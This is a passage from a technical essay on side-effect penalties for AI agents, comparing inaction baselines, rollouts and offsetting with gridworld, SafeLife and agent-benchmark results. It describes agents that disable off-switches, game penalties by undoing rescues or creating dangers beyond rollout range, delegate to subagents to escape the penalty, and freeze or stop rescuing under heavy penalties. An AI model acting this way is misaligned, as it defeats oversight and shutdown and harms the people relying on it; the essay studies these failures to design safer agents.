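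The strongest reason to keep assuming no-ops after the action is that someone may switch the agent off. Suppose a robot opens a window and plans to shut it before it rains. If someone switches the robot off in between, the rain will soak the carpet. A comparison with no-ops afterwards measures the damage that would follow if the agent stopped right after its action, which also matters for a robot in mid-air. A comparison that assumes the agent continues with its own policy does not penalize any risk that the agent intends to deal with later.

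A designer could combine the two by assuming that the agent follows its own policy until a random shutdown. If the chance of a shutdown before the robot closes the window is 1%, opening it adds 1% of the penalty for a soaked carpet. This makes the penalties for the window and the jump more reasonable, but it hardly changes the persistent agent's penalty for disabling the off-switch. If there is a 1% chance that someone shuts the agent down before its second attempt, waiting is worth 246.5 instead of 249, and the penalty for disabling the switch at step 1 rises only from 1 to 3.5.

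## When are delayed effects missed, and when are they charged twice?

A robot opens the front door to go to the store, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Krakovna and colleagues used this example to argue that the stepwise inaction baseline, even with rollouts, gives the robot no reason to close the door. Whether they are right depends on how the penalty counts gains. If we add numbers to the example, a robot that closes the door can get a penalty of 0, 3 or 6 for the vase, even though the vase never breaks.

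### The door and the vase

Suppose the task has five steps, numbered 0 to 4, and the action at step t produces the state at time t + 1. The robot walks to the door at step 0 and opens it at step 1. The vase breaks at time 3 and stays broken through time 5 unless the robot closes the door at step 2. In plan A, the robot walks away at step 2, leaving the door open. In plan B, it closes the door at step 2. Nothing the robot does after step 2 affects the vase in either plan.

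The only outcome is whether the vase is broken. Each time step with a broken vase counts as a loss of 1, without discounting, and full rollouts run to time 5.

| Penalty (before multiplying by β) | Plan A: open, leave | Plan B: open, close |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed inaction baseline | 3 | 0 |
| Stepwise, no rollouts, truncated | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise, full rollouts, signed | 3 | 0 |
| Stepwise, full rollouts, truncated | 3 | 3 |
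| Stepwise, full rollouts, absolute | 3 | 6 |

The fixed inaction baseline compares each plan with a history in which the door stays shut and the vase stays whole. Plan A differs from that history at times 3, 4 and 5, and plan B never does.

Without rollouts, the stepwise penalty for opening the door depends on the state at time 2, when the vase is whole whether or not the door is open. At step 2 the robot walks away and the vase breaks, but it would also have broken after a no-op, because the door was already open. Plan A therefore receives no penalty, although it breaks the vase. Plan B also receives no penalty, but only because the truncated difference counts gains as zero. Closing the door leaves the vase whole at time 3, when a no-op would have left it broken, so plan B's total penalty would be −1 with a signed difference and 1 with an absolute difference.

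Full rollouts detect the harm at step 1. If the robot opens the door and then does nothing, the vase is broken for three time steps, so opening the door has a blip of 3 in both plans. Walking away has a blip of 0. Closing the door has a blip of −3, because it prevents those three time steps of breakage. The last three rows of the table differ only in how they count this −3. The signed penalty counts it as −3, the truncated penalty as 0, and the absolute penalty as 3, as though the robot had done more damage. Lindner and colleagues describe the truncated case when they write that the agent is penalized once for opening the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards.

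These totals change what the robot does. Suppose going to the store is worth 1, β is 0.1, and the time spent closing the door subtracts 0.05. Under the fixed baseline or the signed stepwise penalty, plan A is worth 0.70 and plan B 0.95, so the robot closes the door. With truncated differences plan B is worth only 0.65, and with absolute differences 0.35, so the robot leaves the door open. No positive β makes the robot go to the store and close the door under these last two penalties, because both are at least as large for plan B as for plan A, and plan B also takes longer. A β high enough to rule out plan A keeps the robot at home.

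### The price of preventing harm

A short calculation gives the size of the overcharge for any plan. Let b be the blip of one action, counted so that a loss is positive. For every b,

max(b, 0) = b + max(−b, 0)

|b| = b + 2 · max(−b, 0)

Now add these up over all the agent's actions. The sum of the blips is the total effect, T, by the telescoping identity. Write P for the sum of the terms max(−b, 0), which is all the loss that individual actions prevented, each compared with a no-op at that moment. The stepwise totals with full rollouts are then

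- T with signed differences,
- T + P with truncated differences,
- T + 2P with absolute differences.

For plan B, T is 0 and P is 3, which gives 0, 3 and 6. The robot that jumped beside a glass cabinet and landed safely had a T of 0 and a P of 1, so its totals were 0, 1 and 2. The formulas apply to each outcome at each time, so they require the designer to truncate or take absolute values before summing.

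A stepwise penalty with full rollouts is therefore never lower than the corresponding penalty on the total effect, because a sum of positive parts is never less than the positive part of the sum, and the same is true of absolute values. Avoiding underestimates of harm may not be enough, though, because an agent chooses between plans by comparing their penalties, and P rises whenever the agent repairs something.

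The robot also gets no extra penalty for damaging something that its earlier action would have broken anyway. Suppose that after opening the door it smashes the vase at step 2 to clear a path. The vase would have broken at time 3 anyway, so smashing it has a blip of 0. The whole plan gets a penalty of 3, the same as closing the door gets under the truncated penalty and half of what closing it gets under the absolute one.

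### Rollouts that stop too soon

Most designers can't simulate the future to the end of the task, so they cut the rollouts short. In the next table, each comparison covers a fixed number of future states, starting with the one right after the action.

| States in each comparison | Blip of opening | Blip of closing | Plan A | Plan B, signed | Plan B, truncated | Plan B, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
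| 1 (no rollout) | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | −3 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 (to the end of the task) | 3 | −3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

Plan A's penalty falls as the rollouts get shorter, and it disappears when they are only one state long. If the wind took ten steps to reach the vase, even a rollout of several states would show no harm from opening the door.

The errors in the signed column are worse, because plan B earns a bonus of 1 unless the penalty uses full rollouts. The comparison at step 2 covers one time step further ahead than the comparison at step 1, so the robot gets credit for saving the vase at a time that the earlier penalty did not cover. In a longer task, the robot could open and close the door repeatedly and collect a bonus each time. This penalty rewards an agent for creating dangers just beyond the range of its rollouts and then removing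 them.

A designer can remove the bonus by ending every rollout at the same time instead of after the same number of steps, because the penalty for opening and the credit for closing then cover the same period. The planning agents of Turner and colleagues use a common endpoint of this kind. Their penalty measures what the agent could still attain at that point, so a later danger to a vase affects the penalty only if it reduces what the agent could attain. If the agent could still save the vase easily, the penalty hardly changes.

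### Delayed effects against offsetting

In a second example, a car earns a reward for reaching the end of a straight road. Once it has accelerated, it keeps rolling even if it takes a no-op. A pedestrian is crossing ahead at a red light. In the rollout from the moment the car accelerates, it runs the light and hits the pedestrian, so it is penalized for the accident immediately, whether or not it later brakes. The accident is then the default outcome, so a truncated penalty gives no credit for braking, and an absolute one penalizes braking as much as the accident.

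Under the truncated penalty, a small gain in reward is then enough to make the car run the light. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.904 if the car runs the light and arrives in ten steps, and 0.886 if it stops and arrives in twelve, a difference of 0.018. The fixed inaction baseline compares the car's behavior with a history in which it never moves and the pedestrian crosses safely, so stopping avoids the entire penalty.

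Braking and closing the door are both examples of offsetting, which the stepwise baseline was supposed to discourage. Krakovna and colleagues had supported that baseline but later recommended the fixed one as a more reliable way to avoid delayed side effects. They argue that some offsetting is desirable, depending on whether the effect is the purpose of the task. The agent should undo the effects of opening the door, which is only a means of getting to the store, but it shouldn't undo the rescue of a vase from a conveyor belt when the rescue is the task. A stepwise penalty that discourages all offsetting can't make this distinction.

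Suppose one action causes a loss of L and a later action undoes it. With full rollouts, the repair changes the total penalty by f(−L), where f converts differences into penalties. The agent has a reason to make the repair only if f(−L) is negative, so that the repair lowers the total penalty. But f depends only on the size and sign of the change. If an open door and a locked shed both count as a loss of L, the robot gets the same credit for closing the door behind it as for unlocking a shed that its task was to lock, so no choice of f can encourage closing the door and discourage unlocking the shed.

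Partial credit doesn't resolve this either. Suppose the penalty gives back a fraction κ of each loss that an action prevents, so that κ is 1 for a signed difference and 0 for a truncated one. The penalty for plan B is then 3(1 − κ). With the earlier figures, the robot closes the door only if κ is above one sixth. At that value it would also gain about 0.32 by unlocking the shed, which would otherwise stay locked for 19 more time steps. Partial credit works only if the repairs people want happen to sacrifice little reward and the ones they don't want happen to sacrifice a lot.

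The information that separates the two cases has to come from somewhere else. Krakovna and colleagues would put it in the task reward, by rewarding the agent for as long as the task remains done. Lindner and colleagues suggest looking at a causal diagram of the task and protecting whatever follows from reaching the goal. This handles the door and the rescued vase, but finishing a task can also cause harm. If a robot's task is to heat a house and the heat starts to wilt the plants, the wilting follows from reaching the goal, but the owner would still want the robot to water them.

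### What signed differences cost

Signed differences handle every part of the door example correctly, but they have drawbacks. One is unwanted offsetting, as when the robot that locks the shed goes back to unlock it. Another is that a benefit in one place can cancel a harm in another. Suppose a robot breaks a vase, a loss of 3, and on the same trip shuts a window just before rain would have ruined a rug for three time steps, a gain of 3. Its signed total is 0, although the owner has lost a vase and never asked the robot to protect the rug.

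This kind of cancellation is less dangerous when the two acts are separate. The robot gets its credit for the rug whether or not it breaks the vase, so shutting the window doesn't make breaking the vase any more attractive. The problem arises when a single choice has both effects. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI model that runs a chemical plant with a penalty on the mass of waste released. If the penalty uses signed differences in mass, a production process that releases a tonne of poison and removes a tonne of carbon dioxide from the air gets the same penalty as one that releases nothing. A designer who reads a low total as evidence that little has changed would be misled even if the acts were separate.

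Penalties that give no credit have the opposite fault. Lindner and colleagues point out that a plant that can capture carbon dioxide at no cost ought to do so, and an absolute penalty discourages it. A truncated penalty on each substance may be the best of the three here, because it would neither reward the capture nor let it cancel the poison.

Truncation doesn't prevent every cancellation. The formula of Krakovna and colleagues averages the value of each thing over the whole rollout before taking the truncated difference, so a loss now and a later gain in the same thing can cancel. If a robot moves a three-hour power cut from the evening to the morning, the residents lose three hours of power and gain three others, and the penalty is zero apart from discounting. Truncating at each time separately would give a penalty of 3, but it would also penalize harmless rescheduling. Whether it is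 better to average or truncate first therefore depends on whether the residents mind when the power goes off.

### Correction after correction

In some tasks, the agent must prevent a new accident at every step. A comment on the forum post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* gives the example of a car on a winding road. The car would crash at each bend if the driver did nothing, so the stepwise baseline with rollouts can penalize each turn of the wheel. The fixed baseline doesn't penalize the steering.

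The penalties add up quickly if each crash would damage something different. Suppose a road has ten bends with a different shop window at each, and a car that isn't steered hits the window at the next bend and stops. A broken window counts as a loss of 1, measured at the end of the trip. Once the car starts, the rollout predicts that it will break the first window. Steering round the first bend saves that window, but the rollout assumes no more steering, so it now predicts that the car will break the second window, and so on along the road.

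| Plan | Fixed baseline | Stepwise, signed | Stepwise, truncated | Stepwise, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the car and hit the first window | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Steer round all ten bends | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The safe trip has a total effect of 0, but the car has prevented ten losses, so P is 10. A truncated penalty is therefore ten times as large for careful driving as for a crash at the first bend. The car would keep going only if the reward for arriving were large enough, and a longer road would need a larger reward.

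The overcharge depends on how the designer divides behavior into actions. If "drive to the end of the road" were one action, its rollout would contain no crash and its penalty would be 0. An agent can sometimes combine actions in this way itself. Suppose it can start the car and switch on an autopilot in a single action. A no-op by the agent then no longer stops the steering, so no window breaks in any rollout and the penalty for the trip is 0. According to the same forum comment, an agent that builds a subagent, a separate system that acts on its behalf, in effect replaces the stepwise baseline with a fixed baseline for the rest of the task. On a winding road, this gives the agent a reason to delegate even if the subagent drives no better.

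### Actions that cause harm together

In the cases so far, a single action caused each harm. When several actions together cause a harm, the stepwise penalty can still have the right total but assign it all to one action that seems no more responsible than the others.

Suppose a robot opens a window at step 0 and a door at step 1, and the resulting draught breaks a vase. Let the loss be 1 if the vase is broken at the end and 0 otherwise. In one house, the vase breaks only if both the window and the door are open. Opening the window and then doing nothing would not break the vase, so the window has a blip of 0. Opening the door with the window already open breaks it, so the door has a blip of 1. In another house, opening either one is enough to break the vase. There the window has a blip of 1 and the door has a blip of 0, because the vase would have broken anyway. If the robot opened the door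 first, the two blips would be swapped in both houses.

Another option is to remove one action and keep the other, as in the comparison that assumes the agent continues with its own policy. If both openings are needed to break the vase, removing either one saves it, so each gets a penalty of 1 and the total counts the harm twice. If either opening is enough, removing one changes nothing, so each gets 0 and the total leaves out the harm.

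The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it, avoids both the dependence on order and the wrong totals. It is the average amount an action adds when it joins the plan, taken over every order in which the actions could join. With two actions, each opening adds 1 in one order and 0 in the other, so its average is 1/2.

| How to divide the harm | Both openings needed: window, door | Either opening enough: window, door |
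|---|---|---|
| Blips, window opened first | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Remove one, keep the other | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

An even split is less useful for guiding an agent as it acts than it may be for assigning blame afterwards. If both openings are necessary, the robot can still save the vase after opening the window by leaving the door closed, so the blip puts the full penalty on opening the door. If either is enough, opening the window already makes the harm unavoidable, so the blip puts the penalty there. The window's Shapley share also depends on whether the robot later opens the door, so a designer can't calculate it at step 0 without predicting the rest of the plan.

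The Shapley value also doesn't fix the overcharge for repairs. In the first example, opening the door causes a loss of 3 unless the robot closes it. If opening joins the plan first, it adds 3 and closing adds −3. If closing joins first, it adds 0 because the door is already shut, and opening then adds 0 because the robot will close the door in time. The averages are 1.5 for opening and −1.5 for closing. The signed total is still 0, but the truncated total is 1.5 and the absolute total is 3, even though the vase never breaks. Averaging over orders halves the error here but doesn't remove its cause.

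Exact Shapley values also take far more computation than blips. For a plan of 20 actions, calculating the blips requires 21 histories, one for each point at which the robot might stop. Calculating an exact Shapley value requires the outcome for every subset of the actions, or 1,048,576 histories. Many of those make little sense, such as one in which the robot pours from a jug it never picked up.

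In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) used the Shapley value for a related problem, dividing an effect among several agents. They simulated a clinician and an AI model treating a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AI recommends a treatment in each round, and the clinician can override it. In one case the treatment failed, but it would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10. That 82% includes the effects of everything the clinician and the AI would have done differently afterwards.

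To separate the effect of those later decisions from the rest, write Y(x, y) for the outcome with treatment x at step 10 and later decisions y. "Old" means what actually happened, and "new" means what would have happened after the override. Then

Y(new, new) − Y(old, old) = [Y(old, new) − Y(old, old)] + [Y(new, new) − Y(old, new)]

In the first bracket, only the later decisions change, which accounts for 0.374 of the effect. In the second, only the treatment at step 10 changes, and the patient's condition responds to it while the later decisions stay at their new values. This accounts for 0.446. The two parts add up to the total effect because the second bracket starts where the first ends, as with blips. If each factor is instead changed alone from the old situation, the separate effects don't generally add up to the total, as Triantafyllou and colleagues confirmed in a separate test with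 robots delivering objects in a grid.

They then divide the first part between the clinician and the AI. The effects that pass through each of them alone don't add up to the joint effect. Across 8,728 alternative actions drawn from 600 failed treatments, the discrepancy reached 95%. Shares given by the Shapley value always add up to the joint effect. Young proved in 1985 that it is the only rule that does this and also meets three other conditions: agents who contribute nothing get nothing, equal contributors get equal shares, and each agent's share depends only on what that agent adds and never falls when that amount rises.

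Triantafyllou and colleagues divide the part of the effect that passes through the patient's condition among the patient's successive states, according to how much each state reduces uncertainty about the effect. They take the states in order of time instead of averaging over orders, because there is only one such order and so it isn't arbitrary. The same reasoning favors blips for a single agent, whose actions also come one after another. The Shapley value has a stronger case when agents act at the same moment, because their actions have no such order.

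The Shapley value would help with two AIs that each stand ready to do the other's task, and so have almost no total effect individually. If their joint effect is a loss of 1 and either could have caused it alone, each gets a share of 0.5. But the share shrinks as the number of substitutes grows. With ten such AIs, each is penalized 0.1, so an AI that weighs only its own penalty against its own reward would accept a harm that it would have refused to cause alone.

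## What have experiments with different baselines shown?

The open door and the car at the red light are examples that researchers worked through on paper. The main experiments comparing baselines date from 2018 to 2020 and mostly used simple agents on small grids. They give good evidence against the starting state baseline but much less about the choice between fixed and stepwise inaction, because those two led to different behavior in only one task, the vase on the conveyor belt.

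### Sushi, vase and box

Krakovna and colleagues combined all three baselines with unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. They also varied the discounting and compared truncated with absolute differences. Their agents used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a separate value estimate for each action in each state. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes and stopped exploring for the last 1,000. The researchers used a perfect model to get the outcomes of no-ops. The results are averages over 20 random seeds, scaled so that the best possible behavior scores 1 and the unsafe behavior that the task tests for scores 0.

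Two of the three tasks were the sushi restaurant and the rescued vase. In the third, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, while a slightly longer path leaves it where the agent can still move it.

| Task and deviation measure | Starting state | Fixed inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi: relative reachability, attainable utility | fails | passes | passes |
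| Sushi: unreachability | passes | passes | passes |
| Vase: discounted relative reachability | passes | fails | passes |
| Vase: undiscounted relative reachability, truncated | passes | passes | passes |
| Vase: undiscounted relative reachability, absolute | passes | fails | passes |
| Box: relative reachability, attainable utility | passes | passes | passes |
| Box: unreachability | fails | fails | fails |

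With the fixed baseline, discounted relative reachability and discounted unreachability both scored 0 on the vase task. The agents collected the reward for saving the vase and then put it back on the belt. This happened even with truncated differences, although saving a vase seems only to add options, because discounting makes distant states count as less reachable. If breaking the rescued vase would take four steps, the states with a broken vase have a reachability of at most 0.99⁴, or 0.961, whereas in the no-action history the vase is already broken. The agent therefore gets a small penalty for the delay in reaching those states. It loses no reward by putting the vase back in this task, so any penalty is enough to make doing so worthwhile. Without discounting, a state counts as fully reachable however long it takes to get there, so a truncated measure gives the agent no penalty to offset.

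The agent passes the vase task with the starting state baseline because the vase was whole at the start and this baseline gives the agent a reason to prevent change. The same incentive causes interference in the sushi restaurant, but the vase task requires the agent to prevent a change.

The failures are stronger evidence than the successes because Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of the weight β, from 0.1 to 300, for each penalty and task, and kept the one that did best on a score hidden from the agent. A score of 0 therefore means that none of the eight weights worked, while a high score means only that at least one did. A designer without access to the hidden score would still have to find a weight that works.

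Agents with no penalty scored 0.8 on the sushi task and 0.98 on the vase task, so these two tasks mainly test whether a penalty creates a new problem. The box task tests whether a penalty prevents damage, since an agent without one scores 0. But nothing in the box task's room moves by itself, so the starting state and fixed inaction baselines are identical there, and the stepwise baseline gave the same pattern of results.

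In another test, the agent could disable an off-switch that would otherwise end the episode before the agent reached its goal. With the fixed inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch under truncated relative reachability and truncated attainable utility, but not under the absolute versions. Krakovna and colleagues had no results for the stepwise baseline in this test, because their rollout formula assumes a deterministic environment and this one was not.

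### Changing one part of the penalty at a time

Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds, each with a task and a side effect to avoid. The agent earned 1 point for completing the task and lost 2 points on a hidden score for causing the side effect. The side effects were pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person. The researchers drew 30 auxiliary goals at random for each trial, although five were enough in the crate task.

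Most of the agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model, simulating no-ops after each action. Turner and colleagues then changed one feature of the penalty at a time.

| Agent | Comparison in its penalty | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | none | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Full planning version | stepwise inaction, absolute | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
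| One-step version | optimal blip, absolute | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Starting state | change since the start, absolute | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| Fixed inaction | total effect, absolute | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Losses only | stepwise inaction, truncated | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability | total effect, truncated | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |

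The off-switch column shows three kinds of failure. The one-step version assumes that the agent could still disable the switch a step later, so it measures almost no effect. The two truncated penalties measure the effect of staying on but count it as a gain, which they don't penalize. The starting state version compares the agent's current state with the start, when it was on, so it measures little change if the agent disables the switch and a large change if the agent accepts shutdown.

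Krakovna and colleagues got the opposite result with the starting state as the baseline. Under every penalty they tried with it, the agent left the switch alone, probably because disabling the switch is irreversible. The lookahead may explain the disagreement. By time step 9, an agent that has been shut down can no longer attain anything it could at the start, and the planners count this loss in advance. Krakovna and colleagues used no rollouts with the starting state, and their test episodes ended at shutdown.

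Both agents that failed the vase task used the total effect, which an agent can cancel by putting the vase back. The full planning version compares putting the vase back with leaving it where it is, and penalizes the change. It would also penalize closing the door in the earlier example, but the vase task can't reveal this fault because undoing is always wrong in that task.

### SafeLife

The small gridworlds have at most a handful of objects and usually one side effect each. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much larger environment based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbors, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. The agent walks around the grid, adding and removing cells. It earns points for building patterns in marked squares or removing red cells. Green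 patterns don't affect its reward, but they are fragile, and one careless change can spread through them. Some levels also contain spawners, which produce yellow cells at random.

To score side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley run a copy of the level for the same number of steps without the agent's actions. They sample 1,000 further states from each history and calculate how often each square holds each type of cell. The score is the *earth mover's distance* between the two sets of frequencies, which is roughly how much live matter would have to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. This is a fixed inaction comparison. It measures the episode's total effect on the average state over the next 1,000 steps, so it can detect harm that appears after the agent has finished.

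The experiments used agents trained with a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization, and a simple starting state penalty. An agent lost λ whenever a cell left its starting value and got λ back if it restored the cell. Apart from discounting, the total penalty therefore depends only on the final state.

The penalty helped somewhat in levels where nothing changed by itself. On the building task, a λ of 1 reduced side effects on green cells from 0.35 to 0.21 of the maximum, while performance fell from 0.48 to 0.42. In levels with spawners, the penalty caused large-scale interference, as seen in the results for removing red cells.

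| Penalty weight λ | Task performance | Side effects on green cells | Side effects on yellow cells | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 131 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 988 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 998 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 1,001 |

Chance alone produces a yellow score of about 0.1, so the agent without a penalty hardly disturbed the yellow cells. With λ at 0.5, the agent destroyed yellow cells as they appeared, because the grid had been emptier at the start. This repeats the sushi result in a far more complex world, but here the penalty also made the agent take more than seven times as long. On a task that only required walking to an exit, a λ of 0.1 reduced the completion rate from 64% to 6.7% without making the agent any safer.

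In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested an attainable utility penalty on four SafeLife tasks. Random goals over billions of states would be too hard to learn, so they trained a neural network to compress the agent's view into a single number and used that number as the only auxiliary reward. They used the one-step version of the penalty, without rollouts, and compared it with two alternatives that used the same learning algorithm, one with no penalty and one with a starting state penalty.

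| Task | Side effects with attainable utility, relative to no penalty | Reward with attainable utility | Starting state penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, few green cells | 28% | higher than with no penalty | few side effects, less reward than attainable utility |
| Removing red cells | about 75% | about the same | far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Building, more green cells | 63% | lower | fewer side effects, less reward |
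| Building with spawners | 39% | 111% of that with no penalty | usually no reward at all |

The starting state penalty did well on side effects in the three tasks without spawners. In these tasks the starting state is also the fixed inaction baseline, so the penalty closely resembled the score. With spawners, the penalty no longer resembled the score, and the agent wandered around without completing its task.

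Attainable utility reduced side effects in all four tasks even though its penalty and the score have different estimands. The penalty adds up optimal blips on one arbitrary goal, and the score measures a total effect on green cells. They probably agree here because a ruined green pattern is hard to rebuild, so actions that change what an agent can attain often have lasting effects. An environment where damage is easy to cause and easy to repair would test the difference better.

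These results have other limits. Turner and colleagues tested agents on the same levels used for training, and side effects tended to increase with the number of different levels. Unexpectedly, four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one, and they could not explain why. When the penalty had a large weight, the agent stopped moving. *RLVP* (2026) describes a related collapse with a penalty that a program can verify and that involves no baseline. Agents trained on this penalty with no reward for the outcome never completed a task, whatever the random seed.

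### Tasks missing from the tests

None of these test suites has a task designed so that the agent should undo its own earlier action. Krakovna and colleagues used the door example in 2020 to argue for the fixed baseline, but did not include it in their experiments. They also left out the task with a vase on a conveyor belt, which the fixed baseline had failed before. The vase in their new experiments stood still on the shortest path to the goal.

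The experiments tested a reward for being able to complete future tasks. In a deterministic environment, the version with a baseline creates the same incentives as truncated relative reachability with a fixed inaction baseline. When the reward was calculated exactly, this version caused no side effects and no interference. Without a baseline, the agent took the sushi in every episode. When a neural network estimated the reward, interference averaged 0.64 per episode without the baseline and 0.05 with it. The baseline made no difference on the other tasks, which involved boxes, coins and the stationary vase. The experiments therefore support using an inaction baseline, but they don't compare the fixed one with the stepwise one.

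The suites also don't test penalties whose rollouts end before the harm occurs. Krakovna and colleagues' recursive formula covers the whole future. Turner and colleagues' results apply only to rollouts long enough to cover the relevant events. SafeLife's score would register late harm, but the penalties tested there used no rollouts. None of these studies tested whether agents learn to collect the bonus that short rollouts can create.

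A gridworld version of the door task would be easy to build, since Krakovna and colleagues' diagram of it has only six states, but it would teach us little. In a world that small, an agent that learns well will find the policy with the highest total, which anyone can calculate by hand. It is harder to predict what happens when the agent has to estimate its penalty in a large environment. If its estimates miss small differences, it might ignore a bonus that the penalty's definition creates, or respond to one that doesn't exist. A more informative test would be a version of SafeLife in which agents had to repair damage that they could not avoid causing.

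### Recent uses of stepwise penalties

Later papers have used the stepwise baseline more often than they have tested it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) combines a truncated stepwise penalty with an empathy term that rewards the agent for improving another person's situation. The test environments are based on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The environments reward the agent only for reaching a goal, and vats stand on or near its path.

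| Situation | Measure | Task reward only | With side-effect penalty | With empathy term | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty vat in the way | share of vats intact | 0.038 | 0.995 | 0.007 | 0.992 |
| Person in a vat near the path | share of people rescued | 0.987 | 0.003 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Person in a vat away from the path | share of people rescued | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

The penalty stopped the agent from smashing empty vats, but it also stopped nearly all of the rescues that the agent had been making by accident while taking a shortcut. A truncated penalty gives no credit for freeing someone who would have stayed trapped after a no-op, so only the loss of the vat counts. The empathy term restored the rescues by giving the agent a reason to free people, which the penalty did not provide.

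These experiments do not compare baselines, and the paper justifies its choice of baseline with the arguments from the earlier gridworld studies. A vat breaks immediately, stays broken and never breaks by itself, so the fixed and stepwise baselines would both discourage smashing it.

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) apply the form of the attainable utility penalty to language-model agents. They replace Q-values with scores from a group of overseers, and the no-op with a cautious action such as deferring. An overseer can assign any number as a score, so the penalty measures an action's effect on the world only if the overseers predict that effect.

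### Side effects of language-model agents

Benchmarks for language-model agents usually compare what an agent did with what it should have done. *Aegis* (2025) examines five such benchmarks, in which each task specifies the correct sequence of tool calls and the final state they should produce. An agent passes if its calls and final state match. This comparison detects deviations from a known solution, which the benchmark designer has to write for every task.

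*Task Success Is Not Enough* measures side effects separately from task success. A program extracts every successful change that the agent made to emails, calendar entries or support tickets, and checks whether the user authorized it. If a user asks an agent to reply to a customer and the agent also comments on an internal ticket, the comment counts as a side effect. The 11 models completed similar shares of the tasks, but the share of runs with a side effect ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

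The benchmark doesn't simulate a history without the agent, but the result would just be the starting state, because only the agent changes the simulated office. The list of authorized changes separates intended effects from side effects, as β does in an impact penalty. In 45 of the 201 tasks, the request is ambiguous and the agent is supposed to ask a question before changing anything. The list is then empty, so any change counts against the agent, as it would under an inaction baseline. Models made a change in 38.8% of runs of these tasks, compared with a side-effect rate of 8.4% in the other tasks.

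The benchmark counts unauthorized changes instead of their consequences, so it treats repairs much as an absolute stepwise penalty without rollouts does. Suppose an agent cancels the wrong meeting, notices the mistake and restores it. The calendar ends up as it began, but the run still counts as having a side effect, and the restoration is a second unauthorized change. This may be right for a meeting, since the invitees could already have seen the cancellation. But if the agent had changed and then restored a draft that nobody had read, comparing final states would be closer to what the user cares about.

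## Should chance events be held fixed in the comparison?

In most of the examples so far, each plan has had one definite outcome. When chance plays a part, each history can turn out in several ways, and a designer who has chosen a baseline must still decide how to compare them. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin while a robot carries a box, and nothing the robot does can influence the toss. Let Y be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Write Y(a) for the result when the robot acts and Y(0) for the result when it takes only no-ops. With absolute differences, the designer has three options:

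- In the *average comparison*, |E[Y(a)] − E[Y(0)]|, the designer works out the probability of heads in each history and takes the difference.
- In the *same-chance comparison*, E|Y(a) − Y(0)|, the designer uses the same toss in both histories, takes the difference in that one case, and then averages over many tosses.
- In the *independent comparison*, E|Y(a) − Y′(0)|, the designer simulates the two histories separately, with a fresh toss in each. The prime marks the fresh toss.

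The average comparison gives 0, because heads has a probability of one half in both histories. The same-chance comparison also gives 0, because the toss comes out the same way in both. Two separate tosses differ half the time, so the independent comparison gives 0.5 and would penalize the robot for noise alone.

Two other things the robot might do show how much the estimands differ.

| What the robot does | Average | Same-chance | Independent |
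|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the coin alone | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Turns the coin over after it lands | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Places the coin heads up | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Turning the coin over changes every result but leaves the probability of heads at one half. The average comparison misses this change because it averages before taking the absolute value, so the changes from heads to tails cancel the changes from tails to heads. Taking absolute values first prevents the cancellation. With signed differences, the order doesn't matter and all three comparisons agree, because the average difference equals the difference between the averages. They also agree in a deterministic world, the setting in which most published penalties were introduced.

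### Penalties for noise

Under the fixed inaction baseline, separately simulated histories drift apart over time. If someone tosses a coin at every step and Y is the number of heads so far, Y differs between two independent histories by about 5.6 on average after 100 steps. The stepwise baseline limits this drift because both histories start from the state the agent has reached, so they share all earlier chance events. Chance can make them differ only in the latest step and the rollouts.

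The independent comparison can also reward interference. Suppose a customer orders tea with probability 0.9 and coffee with probability 0.1. If the robot does nothing, her orders on two independent days differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If the robot hides the coffee, she always orders tea, and that probability falls to 0.1, so the robot lowers its penalty by taking away her choice. Under the average comparison, doing nothing would give a penalty of 0 and hiding the coffee would give 0.1.

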